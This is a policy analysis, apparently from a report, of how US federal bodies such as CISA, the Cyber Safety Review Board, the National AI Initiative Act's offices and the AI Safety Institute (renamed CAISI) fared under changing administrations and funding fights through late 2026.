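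On 25 September 2026 the administration tried again, asking Congress to cancel about $810 million from 11 accounts, including health and education programs. The fiscal year had five days left and the House was in recess until after the November elections. Four days later the GAO repeated in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) that a president may not force money to expire when Congress has not rescinded it. Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, dismissed the GAO as "hyper partisan". Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, was among the senators who called the cancellation illegal.

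Six states sued in the last hours of the fiscal year, as did a group that helps students from migrant families go to college. *Barrage of lawsuits targets Trump's funding cancellation* (Scholtes, Dumay and Cheney, 2026) reports that Judge Jia Cobb delayed the expiry of $56 million for housing support. Her temporary order kept the deadline from settling the case. Unlike the 2025 dispute, this one mostly concerns domestic programs, so the Supreme Court's point about foreign affairs should carry less weight. The Court's doubts about who can sue could still decide the outcome.

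Courts have dealt more directly with other ways of withholding money. *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (Lieberman, 2026) reports that in September 2026 judges ruled against the administration in cases over canceled teacher-training grants and withheld education research money. A month earlier, an appeals court had thrown out an order against a broad freeze on federal grants and loans. The court considered the case moot because the budget office had already withdrawn the memo imposing the freeze, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*.

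Congress could write tighter conditions into its spending laws, but it did little of that for fiscal year 2026. It set deadlines for awarding grants in a few programs, required some agencies to keep enough staff to do their legal duties, and otherwise relied largely on statements of concern. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026) argues that the administration frequently ignored instructions that were not binding or had no means of enforcement. Many of these instructions were in committee reports, which Congress also used to build the GAO's technology team. The GAO has reason to follow such guidance because it works for Congress, but executive agencies answer to the president.

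The National Science Foundation (NSF), which Congress created by statute in 1950 to fund research, is exposed to both kinds of withholding. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that House appropriators backed a 20% cut for fiscal year 2027, while Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase. The Senate published its draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, and Congress had until 11 December to pass a budget or extend temporary funding again.

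A larger appropriation would not guarantee that the NSF spends the money as Congress intends. Records reported by FedScoop, a government technology news site, show that the White House and the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting initiative, were involved in terminating NSF grants. The foundation is also short of leaders. AIP's *Science Policy This Week* (2026) reports that its acting head plans to leave at the end of 2026 and that a Senate committee canceled its vote on the president's nominee after the committee's Republican chair opposed him.

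Congress can limit the damage from a pocket rescission by making money available for several years, since the tactic works only on money that is about to expire. But this does not help an agency if Congress cuts its new appropriation. The Senate's November drafts also cover NIST, so CAISI, NIST's center for testing AI models, faces the same yearly funding decisions.

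## CISA and the Cyber Safety Review Board

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) housed two cybersecurity bodies with different legal bases. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the government's main civilian cyber defense agency and is separate from CAISI, the center that tests AI models. Congress created CISA by statute in 2018, during Trump's first term. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, was based on section 5 of an executive order that Biden signed in May 2021. The new administration dismissed the board's members in its first days, and the seats were still empty in late 2026. CISA lost about a third of its staff but kept operating and had begun to hire again.

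### How the board worked

Biden's order told the secretary of homeland security to set up the board, which began work in February 2022. Its model was the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates plane, train and road accidents to find their causes rather than to punish anyone. Officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency served with experts from the technology industry. The board had 15 members in January 2024, all with other jobs. Members often had to step aside from a review because of ties to a company involved. The board could consult extra experts on a case but could not easily give them a vote.

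The board could not compel companies to hand over documents or answer questions, and it could only recommend changes. Greene, who led the White House team that drafted the order and later served on the board, describes its three completed reviews in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025).

One review examined a flaw in Log4j, open-source software used around the world. Another covered Lapsus$, a hacking group that broke into large organizations with simple techniques. The Federal Communications Commission later cited the Lapsus$ report when it warned mobile carriers about criminals who take over customers' phone numbers. Greene considers the March 2024 report the most significant. It concerned Chinese hackers who broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023 and stole tens of thousands of messages from senior US government accounts. The board found that Microsoft, which had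 cooperated voluntarily, could have prevented the intrusion, and it criticized the company's security culture. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, a change that Greene credits to the board.

### The statute DHS proposed

In April 2023 DHS asked Congress to write the board into law. Under the draft, CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*, the secretary would appoint all of the board's members, up to 20, split almost evenly between federal officials and outsiders. Outside members would serve two-year terms without pay and could not take part in reviews in which their employer had a financial interest. The secretary would have to give the board permanent staff.

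The main new power in the draft was the subpoena, which DHS needed a statute to get because Biden's order could not grant it. The board would first ask for the information. If the response was inadequate, the federal members could approve a subpoena by a two-thirds vote, and the attorney general could go to court to enforce it. Outside members could recommend a subpoena but not vote on it, which would make it harder for companies to use the power against competitors. To encourage cooperation, the draft kept voluntarily provided material out of lawsuits and public records requests, and barred regulators from using it to take action against the company that provided it.

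However, the draft put no limit on the secretary's power to dismiss members. A later secretary could probably have dismissed all of them, but would still have had a legal duty to maintain a board.

### Objections in the Senate

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which oversees DHS, held a hearing on the board in January 2024. The three witnesses all supported having a board but disagreed about its design (*The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024).

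Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company that serves small businesses, objected that the board's members were part-time and had conflicts of interest. Wheeler said that if the NTSB worked the same way, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive would investigate plane crashes. Wheeler wanted an independent agency with full-time investigators. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group of 80 large technology companies, said some of those companies thought the board needed industry's knowledge, while others feared that the few firms with seats would favor their own interests. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued that people with no possible conflict would know too little about the systems under investigation. Herr suggested a core of full-time members, with substitutes for anyone who had to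 step aside.

Senator Maggie Hassan counted at least 14 other government bodies that review cyber incidents, and asked why this one deserved its own statute. Herr answered that the board could look for the causes of a failure without assigning blame, choose its own cases and return to old incidents whose importance had become clear. But Herr and Miller thought the board duplicated other work when it studied a hacking group instead of a specific incident. Wheeler complained that the board's first two reports mostly advised companies to patch their software and use stronger logins, which the industry already knew to do. The Microsoft report two months later addressed much of this criticism, because the board interviewed people involved in a specific breach and found serious errors that nobody had disclosed.

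The witnesses also disagreed about whether the board should have subpoena power. Wheeler thought an independent board should, but not one that included companies' competitors. Miller called the idea premature because CISA was still writing rules under a 2022 law that would require many companies to report cyber incidents. Miller also worried that subpoenas would damage CISA's cooperative relationship with industry. Herr considered subpoenas a normal investigative tool and pointed out that the NTSB can issue them but is neither a regulator nor a police force.

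Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether the president could secure the board's independence by executive order, since legislation is so hard to pass. Miller preferred a statute because Congress holds hearings and consults the people affected, whereas an order is "a little bit more of a black box". Such deliberation can be slow. Herr noted that the United States got its first body for investigating civil air accidents in the 1920s, but that the NTSB did not take its current form until the 1970s. Congress did not pass the DHS draft, so a year after the hearing Biden's order was still the board's only legal basis.

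### The dismissals of January 2025

By late 2024 the board had opened a fourth review, into Salt Typhoon, the name private security researchers gave to a Chinese group that had broken into American telecommunications companies. CISA was still helping the victims, and some companies feared that CISA would share what they told it with the board. The board's charter encouraged this suspicion, because under it the board sent its recommendations to the secretary through CISA's director. Greene calls the lack of visible separation from CISA perhaps the biggest mistake in the board's design.

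The board's review of Salt Typhoon ended when Benjamine Huffman, the acting DHS secretary, dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees in a memo of 20 January 2025. Huffman wrote that the decision would eliminate "misuse of resources" and that the departing members were welcome to reapply. Trump revoked other cybersecurity orders but kept the one that had established the board. The board therefore still formally existed, but it had no members and never published its findings.

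The same memo removed the members of a board that Congress had required by statute. After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the first Trump administration set up a clearinghouse for advice on school safety. In 2022 Congress wrote the clearinghouse into law and required it to have an external advisory board. The board met once, in October 2024. *Trump Admin. Axes Newly Created School Safety Board* (Blad, 2025) reports that three members were told of their dismissal within days of the inauguration. DHS did not answer when asked whether it would appoint a new board. Tony Montalto, a member whose daughter died at Parkland, hoped to rejoin.

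At the end of January 2025, the Cyber Safety Review Board and the school safety board had no members, although the legal basis for each was intact. Only Congress could abolish the school safety board, but a legal requirement cannot make a reluctant administration fill the seats. Trump's dismissals soon left the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, also created by statute, without a quorum.

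In September 2025, Greene urged the administration to appoint new members to the Cyber Safety Review Board and change how it worked. The proposals included public criteria for choosing cases, temporary voting members with relevant expertise, a limited power to compel cooperation, and moving the board out of CISA. The administration could make all of these changes without Congress except granting the power to compel cooperation.

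In November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email service, air traffic, JPMorgan Chase and a classified network at the National Security Agency within a few days. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, argued that the public had only the affected organizations' own explanations. No independent board existed to check a growing suspicion that the failures were caused by the use of AI and the rush to patch flaws that AI had discovered. In September, Senator Ed Markey had proposed a statute creating a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Trump could have revived the Cyber Safety Review Board much faster by appointing members, but had not done so in almost two years.

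### CISA's losses after January 2025

CISA also had political enemies. It had helped debunk Trump's claims that the 2020 election was rigged, and Republicans had complained for years that its work against online disinformation singled out conservatives. The Biden administration ended that work but denied that it had restricted free speech.

Matishak (2026) reports in *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* that CISA lost more than 1,000 people, a third of its workforce, during Trump's second term. The White House also asked Congress for large budget cuts. Starks (2026) reports in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* that Republicans in Congress approved some of the cuts and resisted others. By September 2026 the agency was trying to hire hundreds of people, even though its latest budget request called for further reductions.

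The administration also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, through which the government had worked with industries such as energy and water on shared security problems. Its planned replacement was still not running in November 2026. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share intelligence about attacks, said CISA was issuing fewer alerts because it had lost staff and money. The agency stayed largely in the background before the 2026 midterm elections, although it offered free security scans and ran a center for sharing information about threats.

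CISA's director needs Senate confirmation, and the agency has not had a confirmed director since January 2025. Trump's first choice, Sean Plankey, withdrew in April 2026 after senators had held up his nomination for months, partly to gain leverage on unrelated matters. Nick Andersen had been acting director since February. Federal law normally limits acting service to 210 days, but a new nomination pauses the count. Starks (2026) reports in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* that officials also considered keeping Andersen on under a different title. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, said a confirmed director helps CISA compete for its priorities within the government.

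On 9 November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, an executive at the software company Palantir. *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026) reports that LoSapio promised at a hearing to find the gaps left by the cuts but would not say that the agency needed a larger budget. LoSapio also denied that the events of 6 January 2021 were an attack on the Capitol. *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, planned to place holds, objections that can delay a vote. If the Senate does not vote before it adjourns, Trump will have to resubmit the nomination to a Senate with a Democratic majority.

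The 2018 statute therefore protected CISA's existence but not its size, programs or leadership. CISA still had much more to rebuild from than the review board did. John Zangardi, a former DHS official, said morale had improved under Andersen, and the leaders of both parties on the House Homeland Security Committee praised Andersen's work. After Democrats won both houses in November 2026, Hassan, who is in line to chair the Senate committee, called for reversing the cuts. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that Bennie Thompson, who expects to chair the House committee, promised to help speed up hiring. A new majority can fund staff, but the administration still decides whom to hire and has sometimes withheld money that Congress provided.

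CISA was probably protected by more than its statute. Federal offices, states and infrastructure companies rely on its daily work, while the review board met only to study particular incidents. Abolishing CISA would have disrupted more people than abolishing the board, whatever CISA's legal form.

### The information-sharing law and its expiry date

Some statutes also contain a sunset clause, which makes them expire unless Congress renews them. One is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which, like the agency, is called CISA. It shields companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share technical evidence of cyberattacks with the government or one another. According to Lawfare (2025), Congress made the law's powers expire after ten years because enough people were worried about them in 2015.

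Congress missed the 2025 deadline to reauthorize the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and has since relied on short extensions. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* and *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describe the first two extensions, and DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) describes the latest.

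| Period | Legal protections | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed | Let the original law expire |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force | Renewed the law in the bill that reopened the government after a shutdown |
| 30 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed | Missed the new deadline |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force | Renewed the law in a spending act, with effect back to September 2025 |
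| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force | Renewed the law in a temporary funding bill |

A long-term renewal of the law has support from both parties, Trump's senior cyber officials and industry. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, who will accept it only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the law with the agency that shares its initials. In 2025 Paul canceled a committee session at which Peters expected members to consider a renewal, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

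A sunset clause reverses the usual advantage of a statute, because opponents can end the law by preventing a vote on renewal instead of winning a vote to repeal it. A committee chair can often do that alone. Supporters of the information-sharing law got around Paul by attaching short extensions to funding bills that Congress had to pass, but this tied the law to disputes over government funding.

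The lapses seem to have done limited damage so far. Daniel told Roll Call that companies already sharing information had not changed much, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged others from starting. An expiry date should prompt lawmakers to update a law, but Daniel said the dispute over renewal had instead distracted from other cybersecurity policy. The law could use new definitions for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another on its answers. Daniel proposed a medium-term renewal of the existing text to give Congress time to revise it for AI.

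In November 2026, 35 business groups asked congressional negotiators to include a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law in the annual defense authorization act. They argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders need legal certainty to share warnings just as fast. Only the House version of the act included the ten-year renewal (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Paul will lose the committee chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027, but he has blocked cybersecurity bills while in the minority before.

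## The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and the bodies it created

Congress wrote most of Trump's first executive order on AI into law less than two years after he signed it, whereas Biden's order on the Cyber Safety Review Board never became a statute. The law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, also created new bodies, including a coordinating office in the White House and a committee of outside advisers. It has been in force under three administrations, but it sets few requirements for how active each body must be.

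### From executive order to statute

In February 2019 Trump ordered federal agencies to carry out the American AI Initiative by investing more in AI research, opening up government data and computing power, helping set technical standards, training workers and cooperating with allies. The White House had already formed a Select Committee on AI in 2018 to coordinate agencies' research. In 2020 the White House announced a set of AI research institutes with the National Science Foundation (NSF).

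The bill that became the act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), dates from 12 March 2020. Congress put a version of it into the annual defense authorization act, which Trump vetoed that December for reasons unrelated to AI. According to ITPro's *White House launches AI Initiative Office*, he objected that the defense act did nothing about Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Congress overrode the veto, and both acts became law on 1 January 2021.

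Some official documents get this history wrong. The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which the act created, wrote in a January 2025 draft report that Trump had signed the act on 20 December 2019. That was the day he signed the previous year's defense act.

In January 2021 the White House published a list of what Congress had codified. The list included the five aims of the 2019 order, the Select Committee, the research institutes, regular updates to a national research plan and a yearly total of federal spending on AI research. Congress had also expanded the order's work on standards by adding a risk framework, and its work on data and computing by adding a plan for a shared national computing resource.

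The 2019 order also lasted. The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in force in July 2025, drawn from five laws, six executive orders and three White House guidance documents. Trump signed all six orders, two of them in his first term. Biden left those two in place for four years, whereas Trump revoked Biden's main AI order, which had more than 100 requirements, on the first day of his second term. Both parties supported the 2019 order's aims in research, standards and training, so Biden had little reason to revoke it. The survival of the 2020 act is therefore weak evidence of how well a statute can withstand a hostile president.

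The act's definition of AI has been especially durable. Counsel Stack's online copy of the code, *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, gives the definition, followed by notes that Trump revoked two of Biden's AI orders. Trump's replacement order of January 2025 uses the statutory definition, as Biden's had.

### What the act requires

The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) sets out most of the bodies, and a separate section of NIST's statute covers the risk framework.

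| Body or program | Main duties | End date in the law |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative | Umbrella for federal AI research, education and coordination | 1 January 2031 |
| National AI Initiative Office | Supports the two committees, answers inquiries from agencies and the public, does outreach | None of its own |
| Interagency committee | Coordinates agencies, updates a strategic plan at least every three years, reports yearly on budgets | None of its own |
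| National AI Advisory Committee | Advises the president and the office, reports at least every three years | None of its own |
| Task force on shared computing | Plans a National AI Research Resource | 90 days after its final report |
| AI research institutes | Receive grants for research and training | Five-year awards, renewable |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Gives organizations voluntary guidance, which NIST must update | None |

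Congress exempted the advisory committee from the rule that ends most such committees after two years, so a secretary cannot close it by letting its charter expire. The Initiative's 2031 end date is a larger threat. The office and both committees have no expiry dates of their own, but they exist to serve the Initiative and would have little left to do without it. The framework is probably safe, because NIST's statute requires the agency to maintain it regardless of the Initiative.

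Congress gave the Initiative Office no separate budget. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House science office, must provide "sufficient staff", who may be on loan from other agencies. OSTP's director chooses the head of the Initiative Office, and the law sets no term for the job.

The act requires OSTP to form the interagency committee through the National Science and Technology Council, which President Clinton created by executive order in 1993. A later president could revoke that order, though OSTP would still have a statutory duty to coordinate the agencies.

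### Legal existence and activity

The first Trump administration opened the Initiative Office in January 2021, days before its term ended. FedScoop reported that its founding director was Lynne Parker, also the deputy chief technology officer. The administration also expanded the 2018 Select Committee to serve as the act's interagency committee. In September 2025 the GAO still listed that committee among the groups overseeing federal AI work, with the rotating co-chairs the act requires.

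The National AI Advisory Committee started late. The act required its first report by 1 January 2022, but the committee dates its work from 2022. In its draft report for the second Trump administration, the committee tied its advice to Trump's earlier orders and asked to meet the new AI officials. It also recommended that the administration "fully staff and resource" the Initiative Office, which suggests that the office was understaffed four years after it opened.

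The GAO's 2025 report named the office and the advisory committee among ten groups with a role in overseeing federal AI. The report aimed to describe each group's responsibilities and relied largely on laws, charters and websites, so it confirms that the two bodies legally existed but not that they were active. Officials from OSTP and the White House budget office, which hold many of the duties, declined to meet the auditors, though OSTP sent written comments.

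The act also makes it hard to detect an inactive advisory committee, because it does not say how many members the committee must have or how often it must meet. The Department of Homeland Security emptied its statutory committees in 2025, and nothing in the 2020 act would stop a commerce secretary from leaving seats vacant. The clearest sign of inactivity would be a missed report, but reports are due only every three years.

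Meanwhile, other officials have taken the lead on AI in the White House. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) described a dispute in June between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, over the administration's response to AI. In October, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would take over the AI portfolio. Ten days later, *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that a White House AI task force had adopted its charter.

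The 2020 act gives none of these officials a leading role. Its office was meant to be the central point for coordinating AI policy, but a president can assign the important work to anyone. Doing so requires no repeal of the act, and Congress would find it hard to prevent because presidents choose their own advisers.

The research institutes are in a stronger position than the office because they receive money and bring together universities, companies and other partners that would notice if the money stopped. But Congress made the program subject to available funds, and the NSF, which runs it, faces the proposed cuts and canceled grants described earlier.

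The strategic plan has continued through executive action. In April 2025, the NSF asked the public for ideas for a new version. That July, the administration published its AI Action Plan, a list of 103 policy recommendations, which put OSTP in charge of the update. Congress is also considering changes to the act. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a January hearing was meant to inform a reauthorization, and one bill would amend the act to establish CAISI.

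### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress required NIST to develop a framework for trustworthy AI but left its use voluntary. Under the U.S. Code, NIST had two years from 1 January 2021 to develop the guidance and must "periodically update" it. The guidance had to cover how to develop trustworthy systems, assess them and reduce their risks, and define the qualities that make an AI system trustworthy, such as whether people can explain its outputs.

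NIST published the first version of the framework on 26 January 2023, less than four weeks late. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *NIST Releases Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), describes several drafts and comments from hundreds of contributors. NIST's announcement described the framework as voluntary. Its four functions are "govern" (policies and responsibility), "map" (identifying the risks of a particular use), "measure" (testing and tracking those risks), and "manage" (deciding what to do about them).

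The AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The statute offers little protection against this because it requires NIST to have a framework and revise it, but leaves most of the wording to the agency. NIST must work with other public and private organizations, but the act requires a chance for public comment only "as appropriate". An administration could therefore change the framework's recommendations to companies while complying with the law. This form of conversion would be much harder with an agency rule. In January 2026 the House Science Committee still described the revision as a recommendation.

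The framework has gained legal weight outside the federal government. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* reports that courts already use frameworks like NIST's to judge whether a company took reasonable care, even in states with no AI law. Colorado's AI Act, in its original form, required companies using AI for certain important decisions to have a risk program aligned with a recognized framework, such as NIST's or the international standard for managing AI systems.

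These uses make the framework harder to abandon, since lawyers and compliance staff have built on it. They also widen the effects of any rewrite, because a state law that refers to the NIST framework may incorporate the new text. Colorado reduced that risk by also listing the international standard, which no American administration can edit.

### Shared computing for researchers

University researchers often cannot afford the computing power needed to study advanced AI. The 2020 act set up a 12-member task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) that would give researchers access to computers and data. Government, universities and private organizations each supplied four members. The task force published its final report in January 2023 and closed soon afterwards, as the law required.

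The act did not require the government to build what the task force proposed. In October 2023, Biden ordered the NSF to start a pilot, which it did in 2024. The pilot survived after Trump revoked the order, perhaps partly because it had other legal support. The act directs the NSF to ensure "adequate access" to research infrastructure for AI, which may include partnerships with companies that provide cloud computing. The pilot also suited the new administration, whose Action Plan recommended building on it. The NSF later announced an operations center to run the resource on a more lasting basis.

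By August 2026 the resource had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to NSF figures in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Thirteen federal agencies and 28 private contributors had contributed to it. Under policy feedback theory, users in every state and companies with a stake in the program are the kind of constituency that would defend it. However, private contributors can leave more easily than taxpayers can, and the users pay nothing and have few ways to organize.

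The CREATE AI Act would establish the NAIRR in statute. The House Science Committee approved it in 2024, and sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. It had not become law when the committee prepared its January 2026 hearing. Until it does, the resource depends on the NSF's general powers, annual funding and donated computing. The law would give the resource a firmer claim on the NSF's attention, but Congress would still have to fund it.

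The Wilson Center's audit found a similar limit across the whole Action Plan. Of the plan's 103 recommendations, the administration had completed a public output for seven, partly carried out 54 and had nine in progress. The auditors could not verify the other 33 from public evidence. Agencies had done best where a recommendation called for a document, and worse where it needed appropriations, construction or sustained coordination.

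### Rules for the government's own use of AI

Congress took a different approach to AI inside federal agencies, requiring the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue guidance, which OMB can later replace. It did so in the AI in Government Act of 2020, passed in December 2020 as part of a large spending law, and in the Advancing American AI Act, passed in December 2022 as part of the defense act for fiscal year 2023.

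In December 2023, three years after the first of these laws passed, the GAO reported that OMB still had not issued the required guidance on acquiring and using AI, so agencies could not write the plans that were supposed to be consistent with it. By then, Biden's executive order had added its own instructions, and OMB published a memo on agencies' use of AI in March 2024 and another on buying AI in September. The order seems to have moved OMB faster than the statute had.

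Trump's order of January 2025 gave OMB 60 days to revise both memos, and replacements appeared in April. The changes were smaller than the politics might suggest:

| | 2024 guidance | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Main emphasis | Managing risks alongside innovation | Faster adoption, with fewer barriers |
| Uses needing extra safeguards | Two categories, affecting rights or safety | One category, "high-impact" AI |
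| Safeguards | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight, plus a separate duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight, without that separate duty |
| Chief AI officers | Required in each agency | Kept |

Agencies still have chief AI officers, although the post began with Biden's 2023 order. GovCIO Media's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* notes that the 2025 memo also required a council of these officers, which ends after five years unless OMB's director extends it. The new administration was eager to use more AI and needed someone in each agency to organize it, so it had its own reason to keep the officers.

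The laws of 2020 and 2022 may have discouraged OMB from simply cancelling the 2024 memos, since withdrawing them without replacements would have left a statutory duty unmet. But the duty to issue guidance did not fix the guidance's content. In July 2025 Trump used another executive order to require guidance on buying language models that meet the administration's standard of ideological neutrality.

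Agencies have been slow to comply under both presidents. The GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies in 2023 after finding gaps in their inventories of AI uses and in their compliance with federal requirements. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

The most recent of these statutory bodies is the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, which the defense act for fiscal year 2026 required the secretary of defense to establish by 1 April 2026. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public document showing whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

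Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence, and analyze how such systems may develop. It must also assess what adversaries are likely to do with AI, and propose guardrails that preserve human judgment and let people override the systems. The Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and most of the other named members are the second-ranking officers of the military services.

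Senior members could give the committee influence, but they are busy and may send subordinates. The law requires only one meeting every three months, so the committee may meet three or four times before its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027. The department's leaders may also have little enthusiasm for caution. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and ranked the danger of moving too slowly above that of imperfect alignment.

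Congress has some ways to find out what is happening. A month before the deadline, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to Hegseth about the committee's importance for competition with China and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). The act also requires the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part of the January report, so outsiders will be able to see whether it arrives and how serious it is.

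The same defense act ordered the Pentagon to form a team by 1 June 2026 to create a common method for assessing the department's AI models. It also ordered the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of each major milestone, starting with the team's creation. Congress set no such early check on the steering committee, which has no further deliverables after the January report, although it will legally exist for another 11 months.

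## The US AI Safety Institute and its conversion into CAISI

No law establishes the government's main office for testing advanced AI models. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and it has run tests ever since, unlike the Pentagon's steering committee, which has a statute but no public record of work. The office survived the return of Donald Trump, who revoked the executive order behind much of its work. But in 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing most of its test results. Two bills in Congress would write it into law.

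### Creation by departmental decision

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the main AI order of his presidency, on 30 October 2023, and the Commerce Department announced the institute two days later. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, writes that the department acted at Biden's direction. But Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo created the institute within NIST under the department's ordinary power to organize its own offices, not under the order itself. When Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the institute lost the presidential instructions that had guided it but kept its legal basis.

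That basis gave it little protection, because Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, could have closed the institute with another internal decision. In February 2025, reports spread that NIST was about to make deep staff cuts. Fortune (2025) quoted the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, as saying that eliminating the institute would do nothing to make American AI companies more competitive. The institute stayed open, but according to Longterm Wiki, an online AI reference, its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that month and NIST laid off 73 people.

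### What the new mission dropped, kept and added

In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining in the announcement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The table compares the institute's stated aims in 2024 with the duties listed on the center's NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

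| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research |
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Developers | Voluntary agreements to test models | Voluntary agreements to test models |
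| Guidance | Guidelines on safety and security | Guidelines on security, and help with voluntary standards |
| Foreign AI | Not a stated priority | Assess rivals' models, including for hidden backdoors, and track who adopts them |
| Other countries | Common approaches with allies | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure American dominance of standards |

The new mission dropped the word "safety" and any mention of individual rights. When the Commerce Department named the institute's leadership team under Biden, Raimondo spoke of "working in lockstep with our allies", but the center is now responsible for protecting American companies from other governments' rules. Testing and voluntary agreements stayed, and most of the additions concern competition with China. Of the five focus areas NIST (2026) presented in March, three were about spreading American AI or tracking Chinese rivals,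 and two were about security.

The center's daily work seems to have changed less. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, cites two people familiar with the office who said it had gone on testing and researching advanced models much as it did under Biden. In April 2026 the center evaluated a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which fits the new priorities. But NIST's news list also includes a joint exercise with Britain's AI Security Institute and draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from AI help, and either could have come from the old institute.

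This is a clear case of conversion, because a new secretary redirected an existing office without asking Congress or the public and kept most of its capabilities.

A further renaming in the autumn of 2026 changed even less. The federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). By October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its mission sentence on NIST's current page matches the one in an older description in Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, except that "SI" has replaced "AI". CAISI remains the more familiar name.

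### Why it survived

Lutnick's announcement helps explain why the new administration wanted the tests even though it disliked the institute's old purpose. He promised that the center would keep commercial AI systems "secure to our national security standards". An office that can check a Chinese model for backdoors, or test whether an American one helps with hacking, is useful to a government that sees AI as a contest with China.

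Being part of NIST probably helped the institute as well. NIST cannot regulate, so the institute had issued no binding rules for an administration opposed to AI regulation to repeal. NIST also had a statutory duty to maintain its AI Risk Management Framework, so it would have needed some AI staff in any case.

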